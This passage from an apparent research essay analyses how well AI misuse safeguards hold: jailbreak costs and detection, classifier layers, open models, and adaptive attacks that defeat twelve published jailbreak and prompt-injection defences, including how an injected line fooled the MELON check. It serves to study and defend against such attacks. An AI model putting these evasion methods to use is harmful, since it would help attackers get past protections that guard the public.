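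Hours of expert work also become a worse measure of how well safeguards hold once a program can search for jailbreaks. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Somebody still has to build such a tool, but finding a second jailbreak then takes much less work than finding the first.

How a developer responds to a jailbreak therefore matters as much as how long the jailbreak took to find. Anthropic runs classifiers that block answers immediately, and slower, more accurate ones that check past conversations. It also pays up to $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks and hires firms to watch black markets for them. It says it can often adjust its classifiers to stop a new attack in one to ten days, though fixing a deeper flaw can take weeks or months.

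If a weapons project needed help for twelve weeks and Anthropic stopped each jailbreak ten days after the attacker started using it, the attacker would need about eight jailbreaks. At the public challenge's average of 50 hours per jailbreak, that would take about 400 hours of skilled work. If Anthropic never noticed, one jailbreak would be enough. Much of the protection against a persistent attacker therefore depends on detection, as in Greenblatt's monitoring calculation. Outsiders have tested detection far less than they have tested the filters.

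Dangerous requests are also hard to detect accurately because they are rare. If one conversation in a million were dangerous, a filter that blocked 0.05% of harmless ones would produce about 500 false alarms for each real case. A blocked answer is a minor inconvenience to an innocent user, but a company can't ban or report people on that evidence without further checks.

### Defences that fail separately

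A test of GPT-6.2 Astra shows why the layers are worth having. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, tested the model in the weeks before its November 2026 release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes several versions of the model, some with OpenAI's biological classifiers turned off.

Without the classifiers, an early version rarely refused requests for help evading biological screening, though a comparable version of GPT-6 Astra had refused them. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. Versions with all the safeguards refused throughout.

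The model's own refusals had weakened from one release to the next, but users wouldn't have noticed because the classifiers blocked what the model no longer refused. If an attacker had got past the classifiers, the model would have refused almost none of these requests. Outside testers found the problem while OpenAI still had time to fix it. The production safeguards never failed in this test, but that doesn't show they would withstand skilled attackers working for weeks.

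### Open models and resold access

Attackers who run an open model on their own computers can leave out the separate classifiers, so the only remaining barrier is the model's training to refuse. In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) called that barrier illusory in the Chinese open model DeepSeek-R1 because it was easy to remove. They found the same for some closed models that companies let customers retrain, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku. A closed model can thus lose its refusals without anyone finding a jailbreak if the company doesn't control what customers teach it.

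FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* examined a newer open model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in 2026. A single fixed text got past its refusals on many different requests, so someone with no technical skill could copy and use it. DeepSeek has no equivalent to Anthropic's ten-day response because it can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. A jailbreak for a particular open model will work for as long as anyone keeps a copy of that model.

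Government estimates of how far open models trail closed ones are similar to Epoch AI's. AISI found that the open models DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. CAISI, the US government's counterpart to AISI, estimated that DeepSeek-V4-Pro was about eight months behind on a broader set of abilities.

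Criminals already use the alternatives. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial models.

When access is resold or stolen, a company sees only the account holder and not the person using the account, which makes it harder to ban people rather than accounts. Accounts exempt from some safeguards are especially valuable to attackers. Anthropic turns off some of its classifiers for vetted organisations, such as those doing legitimate biological research, and pays firms to look for credentials stolen from them.

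### What the safeguards hold back

AISI's December 2026 tests give some idea of what people could do with the strongest models if safeguards didn't stop them. The institute gave GPT-6.2 Astra, with safeguards off, its hardest hacking test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model succeeded in all 12 runs. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer".

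According to AISI's own account of the test, the network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in, and the median run cost $168. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The test was easier than a real break-in because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

With the safeguards off, the test can't show how well they work. It shows what a jailbreak could be worth to a criminal. Let $J$ be the cost of finding a jailbreak, $q$ the cost of running the model for one break-in, and $n$ the number of break-ins before the company stops the attack. The cost of each break-in is then

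$$\frac{J}{n} + q.$$

If a jailbreak takes 50 hours at $100 an hour and each break-in costs another $168, one break-in costs $5,168 in total, but reusing the jailbreak for a hundred brings the cost down to $218 each. The 50 hours come from a test about chemical weapons, so they only illustrate the scale. Even a very good filter adds little to the cost of large-scale crime if the company takes months to notice that somebody has got through.

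There is evidence that models could be similarly useful to attackers in biology. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI found that models were up to 90% better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments, and could write experimental instructions that scientists then carried out successfully. Greenblatt had suspected that laboratory work would remain a serious obstacle for terrorists. Good advice on failed experiments reduces that obstacle, though it doesn't supply equipment, materials or practice.

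### Whether total harm falls

There is strong evidence that safeguards make attacks harder. It comes from Anthropic's own tests and from AISI, a government institute with no product to sell, and it covers automated attacks as well as attacks by paid amateurs and specialists. Equally strong evidence shows that safeguards don't stop a determined expert, since experts have broken every system AISI tested, sometimes with automated tools. The effect on total harm is much harder to establish, because it depends on what blocked attackers do next.

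Suppose safeguards turn away a share $b$ of the people who try to misuse a model, and a share $s$ of those people switch to something else that is $u$ times as useful to them. If harm is proportional to usefulness, it falls by

$$b\,(1 - s\,u).$$

How much a filter reduces harm can vary widely depending on what else attackers can use. As an invented example, if a filter turns away 90% of attackers, 80% of those switch to a substitute, and the substitute is 70% as useful to them, harm falls by about 40%. If the substitute were only 10% as useful, harm would fall by about 83%.

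For ordinary cybercrime, open models are a good substitute for the leading commercial ones. The National Cyber Security Centre found nothing new in the attacks it saw, except that they were faster, cheaper and more persistent, and an open model several months behind the best is good enough for that. The attackers may have chosen open models because safeguards had driven them away from the commercial ones, or because open models were cheap. In either case, attacks rose during a period when the leading companies had better safeguards than ever. Nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without those safeguards, so the rise doesn't show that they were useless.

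There may be no good substitute yet for the abilities shown by GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. If the gap that AISI measured stays the same, open models would reach Astra's level between January and April 2027. Until then, safeguards can reduce harm from the misuse of these abilities.

Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons are designed to stop novices who need long, reliable help, the people a 50-hour barrier is most likely to stop. A state laboratory could get past the barrier but needs the model less. If the main danger comes from novices, making the safeguards harder to break may prevent most of the harm even though experts can still break them. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on a judgment about who the attackers are.

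Real cases can't yet confirm that judgment. Cavanaugh and Camilleri mention reports of terrorists trying to weaponise language models, and Anthropic has disrupted some attempts, so the attackers these safeguards are meant to stop do exist. But it's unclear whether the disrupted attempts would otherwise have succeeded, and a company can count only the attempts it notices. Mass biological attacks are also so rare that we would expect several years without one even if the safeguards didn't work.

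Organisations' own security is a second line of defence against hacking that doesn't depend on AI companies. The National Cyber Security Centre judged that good ordinary security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. After AISI published the Astra results, the centre said organisations must reassess their resilience now.

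## What the early research contributed to later safeguards

Safeguards became important because language models became useful to attackers, which would have happened without any research on altered photographs. That research may still have improved the safeguards by providing methods for attacking and training models, rules for testing defences, or people with years of practice at breaking them.

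Papers about safeguards credit the early research. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which concerns small classifiers that read the activations of Google's Gemini models, cites Szegedy and colleagues' 2013 paper and presents jailbreaks as the same unsolved problem in a new setting. But researchers routinely cite old papers that had no effect on their designs, so looking at which ideas they used is more informative.

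### Methods for attack and training

The suffix attack of 2023 has the clearest links to image research. Zou and colleagues cite the panda paper, Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, and studies of "universal" perturbations, single changes that fool a classifier on many different images. They also cite research on attacks that transfer from one model to another. The suffixes were alarming because they were universal and transferred between models.

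The search method more closely resembles earlier research on text. HotFlip, a method that Ebrahimi and colleagues published in 2017, uses gradients to pick small changes to a text that will fool a classifier. AutoPrompt uses a similar search for a purpose unrelated to security, finding prompts that draw out information stored in a language model. Someone would therefore probably have tried gradient search on chatbots eventually. But the text research wasn't independent of the image research, and HotFlip's subtitle includes the term "adversarial examples".

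Gradient search is also much weaker on text, where the program can only use the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens and must then test them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) note that the suffix search takes 500 steps of 512 model queries each, or 256,000 queries in total, to optimise 20 tokens. They call current gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend searching directly over texts, for example by having another language model propose prompts.

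The adversarial training that worked on images keeps searching for new attacks as the model trains, but many designers of language model defences trained against a fixed or weak set of attacks instead. Nasr and colleagues attacked three such defences and succeeded between 96% and 100% of the time. Latent adversarial training is closer to the image method because it also searches for attacks throughout training.

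### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

The rule that a defence must withstand an attacker who knows how it works is much older than image classifiers. Nasr and colleagues trace it to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote about military ciphers in 1883. Image research added practical advice on following the rule and a long record of defences that failed because their designers hadn't followed it.

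Most designers of language model defences didn't follow it either. They tested against fixed lists of old jailbreaks, or ran a standard search with little computing power and didn't adapt it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues judged this testing worse than that of image defences a decade earlier. To show the consequences, they attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of these, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

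The attacks by Nasr and colleagues repeat four steps: propose prompts, score how well each works against the defended model, select the best, and update the method for proposing new ones. One version uses the scores to train an attacking language model by reinforcement learning. In another, a language model keeps rewriting the most successful prompts. The team also held an online competition with more than 500 human attackers.

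| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt optimised to prevent harmful answers | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against prompt injection | 100% |
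| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against prompt injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Use a separate classifier to detect attacks | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate classifier to detect attacks | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether an input stops a model from repeating a secret key | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 95% |

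Fixed attacks, by contrast, had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign.

Attacks on MELON show how much knowing a defence helps an attacker. MELON runs the model on the user's request, then again with a harmless request to summarise the same material. If the model takes the same action both times, such as sending an email, MELON flags the material as containing a hidden instruction. The search program succeeded 76% of the time without a description of the defence, by finding text that happened to work only in the first run. When given a description, it added a line telling any system that was writing a summary to ignore the instruction, and succeeded 95% of the time.

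These results show that a near-zero success rate for old attacks is almost useless for predicting how a defence will do against new ones, but they don't show that every safeguard is worthless. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave attackers plenty of computing power and didn't try to measure how much an attack would cost. When attacking the separate classifiers, their program also had access to each classifier's confidence score, which a company could hide from its users. Nasr and colleagues accept that such classifiers can stop unsophisticated attackers.

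Some researchers have since raised their standards for testing defences. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) calls adaptive testing a prerequisite for credible safety claims and credits the method to Tramèr and colleagues' work on image defences. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) credits the same work and uses an attacking model that reads each reply and revises its prompt. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), every result comes from an attacker who knows the defence, except for one defence, which the researchers say they lacked the resources to attack that way.

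The older practice of testing models against known attacks continues. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index, launched in December, that includes a test of whether models keep refusing under "common adversarial techniques". The test is useful for comparing products, but a developer can train against common techniques, so a good score would be weak evidence that a model can resist an attacker who adapts.

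### Why the old rules are harder to follow

Neglect is only part of the explanation, because the rules are also harder to apply to language models. The first difficulty Rando and colleagues describe is deciding what counts as a successful attack. Early studies checked whether an answer contained certain phrases. Researchers now usually use another language model as the judge, but many judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is useless. A defence that filters answers with a model similar to the judge can get a nearly perfect score while letting through the harmful answers that the judge also misses.

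Defenders also have no agreed limit on what the attacker may do. Some researchers even try to build open models that stay safe after an attacker retrains them. Nobody asked this of image classifiers, since anyone allowed to retrain a classifier could make it inaccurate. Without a formal goal or a limit on the attacker, researchers can't prove guarantees comparable to those of certified defences for images. Companies often update their models without announcing it, so when an old attack stops working, outsiders can't tell whether the company fixed the weakness or only blocked one prompt.

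Rando and colleagues consider the argument that jailbreaks should be an easier problem than adversarial images, because a chatbot should never explain how to build a bomb, whereas an image classifier has to recognise guacamole in some pictures and not in others. They answer that the rule is less simple than it sounds, because an attacker can split the forbidden request into innocent questions. Carlini had been similarly cautious after his talk to alignment researchers. He said that text might be easier to defend because an attacker has far fewer possible inputs to choose from, but that the defences would be much harder to check.

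The title of Rando and colleagues' paper says that this research "Is Not Making Any Progress". That is too strong for commercial safeguards, because AISI's experts now take longer to break some of them. It more fairly describes defences meant to make a single model refuse in every case. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may resist typical attacks better, but they see barely any improvement in the worst case.

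Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues independently reached similar conclusions in the same month in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025). They point out that researchers can no longer rely on one check from image research, which was that an attack without limits should always succeed. Attack programs for language models can already write any text and still often fail, so a failure could mean either that the defence is good or that the attack is bad.

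Schwinn and colleagues recommend studying smaller problems with clear answers. Researchers could test whether a model can be made to use slurs, which a program can detect much more easily than harm in general. Or they could train a model to withhold a secret key unless its input contains a particular trigger. They would then know that a successful input exists, so any search that fails to find one is inadequate. Schwinn and colleagues also want academics to concentrate on open models that others can retest, and to compare defences on shared leaderboards, as image researchers did.

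These proposals would restore the best feature of image research, its claims that others could prove wrong, but they could also repeat its main mistake of testing too narrowly. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that defences against small perturbations failed against simple colour changes, and that people got past most leading language models just by putting a request in the past tense, a weakness that automatic attacks hadn't revealed. Hiding a key for a search program to find is a good way to test the program, but it gives little indication of whether a chatbot will help someone who wants to poison people.

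*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a leaderboard for commercial models that FAR.AI launched in July 2026. The leaderboard estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable jailbreak for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Finding one cost under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. A dollar cost is closer to what matters in practice than robust accuracy, but it depends on the attackers' skill, and outsiders can't repeat the test once a company changes its model.

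Classifiers built to detect altered images had mostly failed, but this was a poor guide to how well text filters would work and might have discouraged companies from building them. Schwinn and colleagues think text filters do better because they can look for dangerous meaning, whereas image detectors had to find changes too small to see. A text filter can also check the model's answer, but an image classifier outputs only a label, which leaves little to check. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers look for dangerous meaning and check the model's answers.

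### Tests that only track capability

Carlini and colleagues, listing reasons to study robustness in 2019, called it a measure of progress "orthogonal to performance". If that was right, image research gave the field a way to measure something that larger models wouldn't improve automatically. Ren, Basart and colleagues tested this claim on several robustness benchmarks in *Safetywashing* (2024).

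They calculated a capability score for each of 26 chat models from its results on 12 ordinary tests, such as MMLU and MATH. The score was the weighted combination of results on which the models differed most, and it accounted for about 71% of the variation among them. They then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each robustness test. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. For image classifiers, they used accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs as the measure of capability.

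| Robustness test | What makes it difficult | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Questions that people wrote to fool earlier models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Typos, paraphrases and distracting sentences | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Word changes from stronger attacks | 45.8% |
| Human jailbreaks | 1,405 prompt templates that people had used | −31.4% |
| TAP | Jailbreaks by an attacking language model | −42.8% |
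| Suffix attack | Zou and colleagues' gradient search | −28.4% |
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that classifiers find hard | 97.9% |
| Small perturbations | Gradient search within 8/255 | −41.8% |

ImageNet-A is almost entirely a test of ordinary ability. AdvGLUE is not much better, because the original questions, without any attack, already had a correlation of 61.7%. Research that only raised these scores would have duplicated what bigger models would achieve anyway. A company could also advertise a larger model's higher score as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

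More capable models did no better, however, against small perturbations and jailbreaks. They may have done somewhat worse, although a correlation of −28% across only 26 chat models is hard to distinguish from zero. Ren and colleagues suggest that fixed tests are more likely to track capability than attacks that search for errors. This can't be the whole explanation, because the jailbreaks they used were also prepared in advance. A likelier reason is that ANLI and AdvGLUE ask for a correct answer, which a better model is more likely to know, while a jailbreak asks for something the model can do but shouldn't.

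The low correlation with general capabilities means that tests using the much-criticised small perturbations measured something that general progress in AI wasn't going to fix, whereas some more natural-looking tests did not. As Ren and colleagues point out, a low correlation doesn't show that a test measures anything important.

### People who moved to language models

The link between the early research and later work is clearer from the people involved than from the methods. Five of the eight people who created RobustBench also worked on JailbreakBench, a benchmark for attacks on chatbots. One of them, Edoardo Debenedetti, later built AgentDojo with Florian Tramèr and others, which Nasr and colleagues used to test prompt injection. Carlini and Nasr had spent years breaking defences, and by October 2025 Carlini worked at Anthropic and Nasr at OpenAI, two of the companies with the most to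 protect.

Tramèr, the doctoral student on Open Philanthropy's early grant to Stanford, later co-wrote the test of thirteen image defences, Rando and colleagues' paper, and *The Attacker Moves Second*. This looks like an excellent return on a small grant, but a student this strong might well have done the same work without it.

Much of the practical testing relied on the security industry and on new institutions. Cunningham and colleagues thank paid red-teamers for making it possible to test Anthropic's newer classifiers, with support from HackerOne, a company that organises rewards for finding security flaws. They also thank the British and American government institutes and FAR.AI, where some researchers had earlier worked on attacks against Go programs.

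### What safety funders asked for

Open Philanthropy returned to the subject on a much larger scale in 2025, when its *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered about $40 million over five months for work in 21 areas. Adversarial machine learning came first and included four of the eight topics that Open Philanthropy marked as its favourites. But the heading was broad enough to cover hidden faults planted in models and tests of whether people could catch AI systems trying to sabotage their work.

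The accompanying guide, *TAIS RFP* by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), explains that the funder was more interested in failures that occur without an attacker than in whether an attacker can succeed. The funder asked for "competent violations", in which a model skilfully pursues a goal that its developers tried to rule out. Mistakes and misunderstandings, such as a classifier labelling a panda as a gibbon, didn't qualify because the funder expected them to disappear as models became more capable.

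The guide also says that adversarial training of language models generalises poorly and makes them less capable, and it asks for alternatives such as latent adversarial training. For background, it recommends Christiano and Hubinger on relaxed adversarial training, and Ziegler's advice to study disasters that require competence to cause. The funding was therefore aimed more at Christiano's problem of rare, catastrophic failures than at the kind of research that filled the image conferences. For this topic, the funder excluded systems that surround a model with filters or monitors, which are the safeguards that have done best against misuse. It hoped to support some work on monitors elsewhere.

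Later figures show more funding for AI safety in general. Coefficient Giving spent $400 million on the field in 2025, with $1 billion expected in 2026, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* attributes over $150 million of 2025 grants to the funder's technical team, and Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports a $36 million grant to Redwood Research. None of these figures is specific to robustness, so the 2025 call remains the best evidence of what the funder wanted.

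### What would have happened anyway

Much of what now protects chatbots probably didn't depend on the image research. People got past refusals by hand before anyone automated the process, so companies would have noticed the problem anyway. Email providers had filtered spam for decades, and software companies already paid outsiders to report flaws. Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing language model defences has more in common with computer security than with research on adversarial images.

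Without the earlier research on images, automatic attacks on language models would probably have come later. The suffix attack appeared within about a month of Carlini and colleagues' guess that a better search would work on text, and its designers already knew from the image research that attacks could be universal and could transfer between models. Finding it without that knowledge might have taken another year or two, and companies might have treated each jailbreak as a separate bug for longer. This is a guess, but the speed of the work in 2023 makes some delay likely.

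Without the early research, testing would probably have been worse, though the evidence is mixed. The rules for testing were published by 2019, but most designers of language model defences still ignored them, so publishing the rules did little by itself. It took people with practice to show that the 12 defences didn't work. Security specialists could have done this too, but they would first have had to learn how neural networks fail. In the meantime, more companies might have relied on defences that seemed to stop nearly every attack.

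Image research also did some harm. Nasr and colleagues describe how researchers treated language models like image classifiers and expected automatic searches to find the worst failures. When those searches failed, weak defences looked strong. On a selected set of tests, human attackers succeeded in every case, while the automatic search succeeded in 69%. Researchers who had started from computer security might have turned to human attackers sooner.

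Only a small share of the field's nine thousand papers seems to have helped later safeguards, mainly the work of people who tested other researchers' defences. That is a reason to fund a few researchers skilled at breaking defences rather than many more defences. But Carlini and Tramèr developed that skill partly because other researchers kept publishing defences, so they might not have developed it in a much smaller field.
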